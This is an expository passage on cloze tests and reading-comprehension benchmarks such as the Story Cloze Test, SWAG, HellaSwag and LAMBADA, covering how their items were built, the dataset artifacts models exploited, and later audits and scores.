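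Among 2,246 Russian and Japanese learners, the blanks that needed more than one sentence of context were not significantly harder than the others. A total score therefore gives little indication of which kind of blank a reader got right.

In *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, Brown (2002) thinks both camps are partly right, because a mechanical cloze test mixes the two kinds of blank and each camp finds the kind it looks for. He adds that many blanks measure nothing in practice. One group of Japanese students averaged between 0.7 and 3.5 correct answers out of 30 when only the exact word counted. Scrambling can't lower the score on a blank that nobody can fill, and it has little effect on a blank so predictable that everybody fills it. Scrambling the same passage can therefore lower scores for one group of readers but not for another.

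### Choosing which words to delete

If deleting words mechanically leaves too many blanks that can be filled from nearby words, a tester can choose which words to delete. *Een bijdrage aan de begripsvalidering van alternatieve cloze-toetsen* (1990), a Dutch study, combined this kind of selection with scrambling. Its test makers wrote multiple-choice blanks that they believed nobody could fill from the surrounding sentence except by guessing. In one example, passengers at Schiphol airport see a film crew with two children, Rob and Wilma, and speculate that the children are film stars from America. The item reads, in translation, "Rob and Wilma would have laughed quietly if they had heard what ___." A pupil has to connect the blank with the passengers' remarks.

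The researchers gave 385 primary-school pupils the normal text, a scrambled version, or a version whose other sentences were about unrelated things. Each blank had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. Pupils got 63% right with the normal text, 39% with the scrambled one and 47% with the unrelated sentences.

A fall of 24 points is far larger than anything Markham found, so selecting the blanks clearly made a difference. But the pupils did better with unrelated sentences than with the right sentences in the wrong order. The wrong options referred to things mentioned in the text, and scrambling put those mentions near the wrong blanks. In the Rob and Wilma item, about half the pupils who read the scrambled text chose the only option that mentioned aviation, which was wrong. Part of the fall therefore came from misleading clues rather than the loss of connections between sentences.

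The 47% is also a problem for the test makers because it is more than twice the chance level. Pupils could evidently narrow down the options using only the sentence with the blank. However, four of those sentences averaged 37 words, while the rest averaged about six. A long sentence can hold as much context as a short paragraph, so whether pupils can answer an item from one sentence is only a rough measure of how local it is.

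Choosing words by hand also brings in the tester's preferences. The Hybrid Text Comprehension cloze (HyTeC-cloze), which Kleijn developed for Dutch texts, limits this by splitting the choice into two steps. The tester first marks the words that could serve as blanks, leaving out any that a reader could predict from the immediate context or could only guess. A mechanical rule then picks from the marked words, such as every fourth one. The procedure removes about 10% of the words instead of the usual 20%, so each blank has more text around it. Synonyms count as correct, since a reader who writes "sick" for "ill" has understood the text. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* argues on this basis that the standard criticism applies to some kinds of cloze test but not to the format itself.

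It is harder to establish whether selecting the blanks changes what a test measures. *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?* reports that 204 Danish adults' scores on a ten-minute cloze test with selected blanks correlated at 0.84 with their scores on a half-hour test of comprehension questions. Correlations for cloze tests with mechanical deletion have been almost as high, reaching 0.80 with reading tests and 0.82 with dictation. Chapelle and Abraham cite a direct comparison by Bachman in which selected and mechanical blanks correlated about equally well with six other language tests.

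Changing the text gives better evidence than correlations. Kleijn, Pander Maat and Sanders (2019), in *Comprehension Effects of Connectives Across Texts, Readers, and Coherence Relations*, added or removed words such as "because" in 20 texts and gave HyTeC-cloze tests on them to 794 adolescents. The connecting words affected comprehension, but only locally. The test can therefore detect how well readers link neighbouring statements, which requires less understanding than following a whole text.

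### Twelve ways to damage a passage

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) extended the method to machines and to many other kinds of damage. They trained BERT-large, a strong language model at the time, on undamaged items from ten benchmarks and tested it on damaged ones.

Let *f* be the model, *x* an item, *y* its correct answer, and σ a kind of damage that should block one skill. They argue that if *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, the model solved the item without that skill, so the item doesn't require it. If the model fails on the damaged item, that doesn't prove the item requires the skill, because a different model might still solve it.

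The table gives the average share of its normal score that BERT kept.

| Damage | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Keep only question words such as "who" in the question | 53.2% |
| Remove content words from the passage | 51.4% |
| Remove function words from the passage | 89.2% |
| Replace each word with its part of speech and a number | 47.4% |
| Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 69.6% |
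| Shuffle all the words in the passage | 61.6% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
| Replace numbers with random ones | 97.2% |
| Remove logical words such as "not" and "every" | 98.7% |
| Remove pronouns | 99.1% |
| Remove causal words such as "because" | 99.6% |

Some of this damage is milder than it sounds. In benchmarks where the system copies its answer from the passage, the answer must stay intact. Sugawara and colleagues therefore cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments, so a passage with a four-word answer still contains intact four-word sequences. When they removed a word, they left a placeholder to mark its position.

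The last few rows of the table are weak evidence because the experiment removed so little text. A SQuAD passage has about 148 words and punctuation marks, including an average of 1.4 causal words, and a third of the questions have passages with no causal words. The 0.3% loss on SQuAD is consistent with a few questions depending heavily on "because" while thousands of others don't.

The result was more striking when the researchers replaced words with labels such as "noun27" and "verb4", using the same label for the same word throughout an item. BERT, which they retrained for this test, still scored 61.2% F1 on SQuAD. A system can't tell what a passage is about from such labels, but it can match the pattern of the question to a similar pattern in the passage, much as Chen and colleagues' classifier did on CNN. On four of the five multiple-choice benchmarks, the same change brought BERT's score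 close to chance.

### Differences between benchmarks

The averages cover benchmarks with very different results. CoQA's questions form a conversation, and DuoRC's are about films. HotpotQA's questions are meant to require combining two passages, and MultiRC's are meant to require information from several sentences. In SWAG, the task is to predict what happens next from one sentence. The figures below are F1 for the first five benchmarks and accuracy for the rest.

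| Benchmark | Normal | Words shuffled within sentences | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 77.4 | 53.0 | 72.2 |
| DuoRC | 58.4 | 35.9 | 56.1 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 43.1 | 53.7 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 90.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 64.4 | 80.7 |
| ARC | 52.7 | 46.4 | 50.3 |
| MCTest | 87.8 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| MultiRC | 78.0 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| RACE | 68.8 | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| SWAG | 85.4 | 80.3 | 85.4 |

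Shuffling sentences can't affect SWAG, whose texts are only one sentence long, but leaving it out lowers the average share of the original score kept only from 95.4% to 94.9%. The score on HotpotQA fell the most, by about 16% of its original value. HotpotQA also has the longest texts, at nearly 48 sentences, so shuffling moves neighboring sentences much further apart.

The small loss on SQuAD agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that one sentence is enough to answer most of its questions. The test that kept only the sentences most similar to the question also agrees with this finding, since BERT retained 75% of its SQuAD score. Sugawara's earlier study had found the answer in the most similar sentence for 76% of the questions, so BERT probably lost the other quarter of its score because the test kept the wrong sentence, rather than because the questions needed two sentences.

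### What remains above chance

The percentages of score kept have a flaw, which is that a system earns part of its score by guessing and no amount of damage can take that part away. Suppose a system scores 60% on a test with four options and 47% after scrambling. It has kept 47/60, or 78%, of its score. But guessing would earn 25%, so its margin above chance has shrunk from 35 points to 22. The share of the margin that it kept is

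(damaged score − chance) / (normal score − chance) = (47 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 63%.

Chance may still be too low a baseline. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted the whole passage, leaving only the question and the options, BERT still scored 41.0% on RACE and 71.7% on SWAG. Replacing chance with this passage-free score in the formula gives the share of the passage's contribution to the score that survives scrambling. The table shows both corrections for the test that shuffled words within sentences. Chance is 50% for MultiRC, where BERT judged each option true or false, and 25% for the others.

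| Benchmark | Score kept | Margin above chance kept | Passage's contribution kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 88% | 77% | 49% |
| MCTest | 80% | 73% | 69% |
| MultiRC | 92% | 76% | 60% |
| RACE | 87% | 79% | 67% |
| SWAG | 94% | 92% | 63% |
| Average | 88% | 79% | 62% |

SQuAD 2.0 has a similar floor, since a system that marks every question unanswerable scores about 50%. When the words in each sentence were shuffled, BERT kept 79% of its raw score but only 45% of its margin above that floor.

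The paper's claim that most of the solved questions don't need grammar is therefore too strong when it comes to word order. On these five multiple-choice benchmarks, BERT lost over a third of what it had gained from the passage when the words in each sentence were jumbled. The correction weakens the result for sentence order much less. On the four multiple-choice benchmarks whose passages have more than one sentence, BERT kept between 81% and 93% of its gain from the passage after the sentences were shuffled.

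### Putting the text back in order

A small loss may also mean that the reader mentally restored the original order. Markham's time limit was meant to prevent this. In their study of machines, Sugawara and colleagues checked whether human annotators could restore the text for 20 SQuAD and 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly. When function words were missing, annotators could guess them in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE ones, but judged that the questions didn't depend on those words. When words were shuffled, annotators could hardly ever restore the text.

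When all the words in a RACE passage were shuffled, the annotators considered 30% of the questions answerable, but BERT got 75% right. One question asks what we can learn about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who begins class by calling up each pupil for praise and a high-five. The shuffled text scatters "individually", "admiration" and "congratulation" among unrelated words, but BERT still picked "He praises his students one by one." The researchers suspect that it used clues in the answer options, and those three words would also favour that answer without any grammar.

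The hand check left out shuffled sentences, which are much easier to put back in order. Five sentences have only 120 possible orders, and pronouns, dates and words like "then" rule out many of them. This hardly matters for SQuAD, where most questions need only one sentence, but it matters more for RACE, where most need more than one. BERT's score on RACE may have dropped so little because the model relied on local cues, combined facts whose order was irrelevant, or worked out how the sentences fitted together.

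After BERT was retrained on text with the words shuffled within each sentence, it kept 91.8% of its normal score on average, up from 78.5% without retraining. On HotpotQA it scored 66.8%, higher than the 63.6% it got with normal text. It may have learned to answer without word order, or to recover some of the order from the words, but we can't tell which from these scores.

Current language models are much better at reading than BERT and may be able to work out the original order of a shuffled text, so a small loss from shuffling is weaker evidence that they ignore order. They may also have memorised the original, as some had in the *OWL* experiment, where they still supplied characters' names when given shuffled extracts from novels. Moving a sentence into an unrelated text, as Markham did, prevents a reader from reconstructing its context from the surrounding sentences, but a model that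 has memorised the source could still recognise the sentence.

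## Choosing the ending of a story

People can put a shuffled story back in order if its events follow a familiar course. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* with 50 five-sentence stories, sampled at random from 49,255 written by crowd workers. Other workers restored the exact order in 82% of attempts, and in 95% for stories by the most reliable writers, although those stories seldom contained words such as "first" and "then". Readers know, for example, that someone loses a phone before searching for it. The researchers built the Story Cloze Test to find out whether a system has this kind of commonsense knowledge about events.

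### Four sentences and two endings

Each item gives the first four sentences of a story and two possible fifth sentences. In one item, Karen's college roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen agrees happily, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate".

In an earlier test, the narrative cloze, systems had to guess a missing event in a chain of verbs, and a system could do very well by always guessing frequent events such as "X said". A test that required choosing between two whole sentences that both sound sensible seemed harder to pass with such a shortcut. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it "safe to say" that any system with a high score on it had some deeper understanding of stories.

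For each of 13,500 story openings, one worker wrote both a right and a wrong ending. Each ending had to include one of the story's characters and be realistic when read alone. Three more workers rated every completed story −1, 0 or 1 for coherence. An item was kept only if all three gave the story a 1 with the right ending and a 0 with the wrong one. This left 3,742 items, half for tuning systems and half for testing them. The human score of 100% results from this filter, which removed every item the raters had doubts about.

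The best of nine simple systems scored 58.5%, while always choosing the first ending scored 51.3%. These low scores were weaker evidence against shortcuts than they seemed. The training stories came only with their real endings, so none of the systems had learned from the workers' wrong endings. Only one system judged the endings without the story, and it just counted search-engine hits for the event in each.

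### How the writing task gave away the answer

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings in the tuning half and never showed it a story. Its features were the number of words in the ending, every run of four characters, and sequences of one to five words, with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part-of-speech label. It classified single endings as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. On the test, where it could compare the two endings, it scored 72.4%. In the same year, Cai, Tu and Gimpel's *Pay Attention to the Ending* reported 72.5% from the endings alone. A system that had the correct answers to 45% of the questions and guessed the rest at random would score about the same.

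The same worker wrote both endings of an item, so differences in personal style could not reveal the answer. But writing a wrong ending is a different task from writing a right one, and people write differently for each. Wrong endings more often began with a name and used negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and". They were also slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47.

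In Karen's item, the right ending is friendly and has seven words, while the wrong one is hostile and has four. A system that had learned that right endings tend to be friendlier and longer would choose correctly without knowing about the concert. In another item, Jim has run up a $10,000 credit-card debt and realises that he was foolish. He then decides either "to devise a plan for repayment" or "to open another credit card". These endings are similar in tone and length, and a reader needs the story to choose between them.

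Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, measured which cues mattered most. Their own endings-only classifier scored 71.5% with all its features, 69.7% with word sequences alone, and 50.3% with only length, tone and grammatical complexity. This suggests that most of the cues were in the choice of words, though a word like "hated" also carries tone. Wrong endings contained more negations. They also mentioned pizza more often, perhaps because workers who needed a wrong object thought of a common one.

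Schwartz and colleagues also tested a language model that did use the story. When it chose the ending that was more probable after the story, it scored only 55%, because common wording is probable after almost any story. They corrected for this by dividing by the probability of the ending on its own:

score = p(ending | story) / p(ending)

This raised accuracy to 67.7%, so the stories did contain usable evidence. But adding the language model's probabilities to the style classifier raised the classifier's accuracy by only 2.8 points, to 75.2%, which was then the best score on the test.

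### Rewriting the wrong endings

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways to get better wrong endings. In the first, workers wrote both endings as before, but with instructions to keep the topic, tone and length similar. The endings-only classifier still scored 70.9%. In the second, workers took a complete story and altered its last sentence until the story stopped making sense. They could change the length by at most three words and could not simply insert "not". The classifier scored 69.5% on these endings.

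The second method could have made the problem worse. Schwartz and colleagues had found it easier to tell a wrong ending from the last sentence of an author's own story (75.6% accuracy) than from a right ending that someone else had added (64.5%). The limits on editing probably offset this effect.

Sharma and colleagues chose the second method and had workers check the results, which left 1,571 items for testing.

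| System | Uses the story | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system on the original test | Yes | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Endings-only classifier | No | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Similarity of average word vectors | Yes | 53.9% | 59.4% |

The best system on the original test used the sequence of events, changes in tone and consistency of topic, which all sound like parts of following a story. On the revised test, it did worse than a classifier that never saw the story. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had relied on quirks of the old endings, which were among its features. This is the most likely explanation, because the cruder word-vector method did better on the revised test than on the original.

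The new endings only partly fixed the problem, because a classifier that ignores the story still scored 64.4%, far above chance. The paper doesn't state whether the classifier was retrained on the new endings. Retraining might have raised its score.

### Filtering out the detectable endings

Another approach is to have a machine write the wrong endings and then discard those that another machine can detect. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) called this *adversarial filtering* in *SWAG*. Their items come from video captions. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

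The procedure works as follows:

1. For each item, generate 1,023 wrong endings with a language model and assign nine of them to the item.
2. Split the items at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Train a classifier *f* on the larger part to give real endings higher scores than generated ones.
3. In the smaller part, find the easy wrong endings, those for which *f*(wrong) < *f*(real).
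4. Replace up to two easy endings per item with unused ones that *f* scores higher than the endings they replace.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new split and a new classifier, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Suppose the classifier scores the real ending 0.7 and two wrong endings 0.4 and 0.8. The ending with 0.4 is easy, so the program might swap it for an unused one that scores 0.75. The ending with 0.8 stays because it scores higher than the real one. Each round uses a new split, so the classifier is always tested on items it hasn't trained on and can succeed only through patterns that many items share.

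This filter keeps each item and changes its wrong answers, whereas Onishi and colleagues' filter for *Who did What* removed whole items. For SWAG, the classifier combined four small models that used stylistic features such as length, word choice and how predictable the wording was. Filtering reduced its accuracy from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any generated ending they preferred to the real one.

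The finished benchmark has 113,000 items with four options each. Five people voting together got 88% right, and the best system got 59.2%. But a system given only the endings got about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle traces probably remained, since their filter had been based only on style.

### What BERT did to SWAG

BERT soon scored 86.7%, almost the human level. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it had mostly learned to tell human-written captions from machine-written ones. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%, keeping 81% of its margin over guessing. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier system had scored with the full text in its normal order.

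A stronger filter would not have fixed SWAG. Zellers and colleagues ran the procedure again with BERT as the classifier, and its accuracy never fell below about 75%. The endings from SWAG's language model were so recognisable that the pool contained too few convincing replacements. When the researchers generated the endings with GPT, an early OpenAI language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

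HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and it added how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. Five people voting together got 95.6% of the new items right, while BERT-Large got 47.3%. Models not used in the filtering also did badly. The system that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

### What filtering adds and distorts

The filter removes cues that a particular classifier can use, and results for other models show that it removes some of the cues they can use too. But it has side effects.

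A classifier can't distinguish a wrong ending that looks human from an ending that is reasonable, so the filter keeps both. After filtering, people got only 60% of the video-caption items right. Workers had to replace the realistic wrong endings over several rounds, and the researchers kept only the contexts on which people agreed most. These changes raised human accuracy to 94%, but they also partly undid the filtering, and BERT-Large's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 51.7% in the final test.

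Lengthening the endings involved a similar trade-off, because a longer ending gives a person more chances to notice something absurd but also gives a classifier more evidence. With WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35%, 40% and 50%. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, a length they called a "Goldilocks zone" because the text was nonsense to people but still hard for models.

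The choice of filter also affects the score. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow items with a smaller version of BERT, BERT-Large scored 63% on them. Its 47.3% on HellaSwag is therefore partly a result of its own role in choosing the wrong endings, and isn't a plain measure of its commonsense. The low score was also a poor guide to how long the benchmark would stay hard. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of 2019 and estimated that, unless methods improved, reaching the human level would take over 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor. A mid-sized open model came within four points of the human level in an evaluation published six years later.

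### Auditing HellaSwag

Epoch AI's *HellaSwag* page still says the benchmark "resists shallow heuristics that earlier models exploited". That fairly describes its intended design, but later models used other cues in the endings. Edwin Chen's *HellaSwag or HellaBad?* (2023) also estimated from 300 items that 36% contained errors.

*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check all 10,042 items in the public validation set, which most people use as the test. Claude marked the correct ending as nonsense in 1.5% of items, and at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5%. Each item has three wrong endings, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Claude rated another ending as just as good as the official one in 21.1% of items, and its answer differed from the official one in 3.7%.

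Claude called the prompts ungrammatical in 95.7% of the video-caption items, but those prompts typically stop mid-sentence for the model to finish, which could explain many of these judgments.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the prompt, leaving only the endings and any opening words they shared. They tested ten models, mostly by scoring each ending separately by the average log-probability of its words. They also tested the two largest models by showing them all four endings and asking them to choose one by number. On average, 68% of the predictions stayed the same without the prompt. The table gives some of the results, with accuracies calculated from the shares of matching and differing answers reported in the paper.

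| Model and method | Accuracy with prompt | Accuracy without | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, rating each ending | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rating each ending | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 32B, rating each ending | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing a number | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, rating each ending | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing a number | 92% | 70% | 70% |

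Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the prompt plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. This overstates what the figure shows about the benchmark, because the 68% includes wrong answers that stayed wrong. Averaged over the tests, models gave the same right answer for about 45% of items and the same wrong answer for about 23%. More than half of Pythia's unchanged predictions were wrong, which may only mean that Pythia is too weak to use a prompt.

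The accuracies without the prompt are better evidence. Qwen got 70% of the items right from the endings alone, so two thirds of its margin over guessing did not depend on the situation described in the prompt. All ten models solved the same 18% of items without the prompt.

Some of this reflects knowledge of the world rather than sensitivity to style. One wrong ending in HellaSwag is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. A model can reject it by knowing about traffic, which is a kind of common sense, without connecting the ending to what came before. Length is a cruder cue that survived the filtering. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

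### The cleaned subset and current scores

Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 items. They removed items with bad grammar, disputed answers or very uneven lengths, and any that at least seven of the ten models had solved without the prompt. The smaller models then scored below chance without the prompt, largely because the researchers had removed many of the items those models had answered correctly. Other cues remained, and Chandak and colleagues' options-only model learned to use them. With the prompt, the larger models did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so the cleaner subset was not harder for them.

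Qwen's 92% on the full set is close to the 95.6% recorded for people, and much stronger models have come out since. We can learn little more about such models from HellaSwag. If Claude's annotations are roughly right, the answer key is wrong on about 4.4% of items, which is also the gap between the human score and 100%. A gain of a point or two near the top may therefore only mean that a model matches the key more often, including where the key is wrong. On the items where Claude found no good ending, Qwen still chose the official answer 83% of the time.

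The testing method can change a score by more than such gains. Qwen scored eight points higher when it chose an ending by number than when it rated each ending. Chizhov and colleagues cite a study in which OLMo's score ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the wording of the instructions. A score of 1% is far below chance, so it can't measure the model's common sense.

HellaSwag can still separate small models, for which many newer benchmarks are too hard. The 16-point gap between Pythia and Llama probably reflects a real difference in how well they recognise ordinary English and ordinary events. The gain from adding the prompt is more useful than the total score for judging whether a model connects an ending with its beginning. Llama gained 15 points and Pythia gained 9.

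## Cloze tests built so that one sentence is not enough

Years after HellaSwag came out, researchers removed its prompts to measure how much they mattered. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test on people while building their benchmark. They kept an item only if people could guess the missing word from the whole passage but not from its last sentence alone.

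### How a passage gets into LAMBADA

The passages come from unpublished novels, which a system was unlikely to have encountered elsewhere. Each passage ends with a target sentence whose last word is missing, preceded by as many whole sentences as needed to reach 50 tokens. The average passage has 4.6 sentences of context and a total of 75 tokens. The system has to produce the exact word without a list of options.

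In one passage, a man with a cigarette holds up his hands and backs away. Julia reassures him that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. He nods, throws the cigarette away "and took the ___". The answer is "camera", which the passage has not mentioned. To enter the benchmark, this item had to pass four steps:

1. Four simple language models estimated the probability of "camera". If any of them had put it at 0.00175 or higher, the program would have dropped the passage, since a word that such a model expects can probably be guessed from nearby words.
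2. One person read the whole passage and guessed "camera".
3. A second person did the same. Paperno and colleagues added this step because a pilot study had shown that the first reader was sometimes just lucky or unusually good.
4. Ten other people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. People take buses, money and advice, and none of the ten came up with "camera".

The first reader's guess was wrong for 84–86% of the passages, because the exact last word of a sentence in a novel is usually unpredictable. The second reader eliminated another 6–7%, and the sentence-only readers 3–5%. About one passage in 25 survived, leaving 10,022. By these figures, roughly half of the passages that two people had solved after reading the full text were dropped because somebody guessed the word from the last sentence alone.

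The best of the first language models got 0.1% of the test items right, and several got none. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage got 7.3% right. The language models scored between 8.5% and 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels. Paperno and colleagues attribute the drop to the need for broader context, but concede that part of it came from step 1, which had removed every passage that simple language models could complete easily.

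### What the filter guarantees

The filter is good but not conclusive evidence that people need more than the last sentence. If one in ten readers could guess a word from that sentence alone, all ten readers in a group would still miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

LAMBADA items cannot be answered from a single sentence, but they don't require anyone to follow a long text. In the example where the missing word is "camera," the clue "shutter" comes one sentence earlier, and in a passage of 75 tokens no clue can be more than a few sentences back.

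It also doesn't guarantee that only one answer makes sense. Paperno and colleagues say people can determine the answers to the surviving items unambiguously, but two correct guesses are weak evidence of that. In one item, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery take turns commenting on a craftsman, and the last line is "'And Polish, to boot,' said ___". The answer is Gabriel, though Heather could just as well have said it. If readers picked at random between two equally plausible names, both readers would pick the right one in a quarter of such passages, and those passages would pass steps 2 and 3.

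Two people are also much more likely to agree on a word if it already appears in the passage. More than 80% of LAMBADA passages contain the answer before the blank, compared with less than 15% of the passages people saw at the start of filtering. Names make up 48% of the answers, and every name occurs earlier in its passage. So although the filter removed the shortcut of guessing from the sentence alone, it strengthened the shortcut of choosing a plausible word from the context.

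### Picking a word from the passage

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, used that second shortcut deliberately. They took systems designed for the CNN items and the Children's Book Test and had them choose an answer from the words in the passage. For training, they used a program to collect 1.8 million passages from the same set of novels, each ending in a word that had already appeared in the passage.

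| Method | LAMBADA test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word-sequence model, free to choose any word | 0.1% |
| Similar model, limited to content words in the passage | 10.7% |
| Most frequent content word in the passage | 11.7% |
| Gated Attention Reader | 45.4% |
| Gated Attention Reader with simple features | 49.0% |

Limiting the choice alone raised an old-fashioned language model from almost zero to 10.7%. The features added in the last row include how often a word occurs, where it first occurs, and whether the word before it matches the word before the blank. Chen and colleagues' classifier used much the same cues on CNN. These cues helped less on LAMBADA, and always picking the most frequent word did far worse than on the news items, so LAMBADA is harder to solve by simple counting.

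The best reader had the right word among its top three choices for 72.8% of the items. Only about 83% of the answers appeared in the passage, so this was nearly nine in ten of the items it could have solved.

One native speaker tried 100 of the items and labelled each with the least understanding needed to answer it. An item could have several labels.

| What the item needs | Items | Best reader | Person |
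|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the blank needs a name and there is only one | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Tracking who is speaking | 19 | 84% | 100% |
| Simple reference to something mentioned | 18 | 56% | 72% |
| A single rule about how a text continues | 16 | 50% | 88% |
| A loose link between events or turns of dialogue | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to | 21 | 38% | 90% |
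| Outside knowledge | 24 | 21% | 88% |
| All | 100 | 55% | 86% |

A reader can answer the speaker-tracking items without understanding what the speakers say. Together with the single-name items, they account for up to 28 of the 100, so a sizeable minority of LAMBADA requires several sentences of context but very little comprehension. The other items are better tests of understanding. One, for example, requires knowing that an explosion makes a noise. The system did worst on items like that, although each row of the table covers at most a couple of dozen items.

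The person's 86% score is the closest we have to a measurement of how many items are ambiguous. The dataset includes only items that two people had solved, but a third person missed 14 of 100. With one reader and 100 items, the 95% interval for the score is about 78% to 91%.

### Scores since GPT-2

In 2019, GPT-2 scored 52.7% on LAMBADA without any training on the task. The best earlier language model that could choose any word had scored 19%. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. In one item, a narrator watches a courtyard full of dancers, feels her feet tapping, and says that aside from writing she has "always loved ___". "To" is a very likely next word, but the sentence has to stop after the blank, so the answer is "dancing". Blocking common function words raised GPT-2's score to 63.2% by removing some of the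 answers that the format rules out, without changing how it read the passage. Restricting answers to words from the passage had helped the systems of 2017, but it lowered GPT-2's score, because GPT-2 could find some answers that weren't in the passage.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gave GPT-3 the same hint by putting several solved examples in the prompt, each a short text with a blank at the end and a one-word answer. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with these examples and 76.2% without any. With only one example it scored 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to make the pattern clear. The smallest version of the model lost almost 20 points with the new format, so the hint only helped models that could interpret it.

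This result also settled a small dispute over whether to keep making models larger. Some researchers had argued against it because doubling a model's size had recently gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. GPT-3 was roughly ten times the size of the previous record holder and beat its 68.0% by eight points, even without examples.

Later gains were small. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model three times as large as GPT-3 scored 76.6% without examples and 87.2% with several. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Google's PaLM scored 77.9% without examples, and 80.5% after a little extra training of a different kind.

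The scores with examples are about the same as the 86% that Chu and colleagues' reader achieved. The most likely explanation for the plateau is that many of the remaining items have more than one good answer. If so, further gains would mostly reflect luck or memory. Confirming this would require comparing the items that models miss with those that people miss.

Models may well answer some items from memory. Unpublished novels were a sensible choice in 2016, but the collection they came from later became common training data. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of the test passages were in its training data. The paper suggests this overlap may explain part of GPT-3's lead over the paper's own model, though GPT-3's developers found a negligible effect. GPT-2 had much less overlap, and leaving out the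 affected passages lowered its score only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Giving a model only the last sentence, as Paperno and colleagues did with people, would test for memorization directly. A model that still supplied "camera" would probably be recalling the book.

Some of the progress was in skills that Chu and colleagues' system lacked. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes training GPT-2 on text marked to show which expressions refer to the same thing. The model's LAMBADA accuracy rose clearly on names and other nouns, which suggests that tracking people and objects had been one of its weak points.

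LAMBADA is still used to compare new designs. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) averages it with six other tests, and the experimental models in *A Dual-Path Architecture for Scaling Compute and Capacity in LLMs* (2026) score between 27% and 31%, well below GPT-2. Scores from different papers can be hard to compare. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports over 80%, but its models see everything except the last fragment of the missing word, and the paper warns against comparing this with whole-word scores. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses LAMBADA to evaluate "long-range contextual coherence", and Epoch AI describes it in similar terms, though a passage of 75 tokens is short for a long-range test.

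### Blanks chosen by teachers

If the wrong options are good, multiple choice removes most of the ambiguity that arises in LAMBADA, where any word can fill the blank. In CLOTH, a benchmark built from English exams in China, teachers picked each blank to test vocabulary, reasoning or grammar and wrote three wrong options for it. Unless the blank tests grammar, all four options fit the sentence grammatically. In one passage, Nancy finds a bunch of something on her desk, and the options are keys, grapes, flowers and bananas. The word "fresh" in the next sentence rules out only the keys. The answer becomes certain only a few sentences later, when Nancy thinks somebody has sent her flowers.

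Crowd workers labeled 18% of the blanks as needing reasoning across several sentences, and another 4% as needing a word or paraphrase from elsewhere in the passage. Xie and colleagues also compared a language model trained on a billion words with people who saw either one sentence or the whole passage.

| | One sentence | More context |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.3% | 85.9% (whole passage) |
| Language model | 69.5% | 70.7% (three sentences) |

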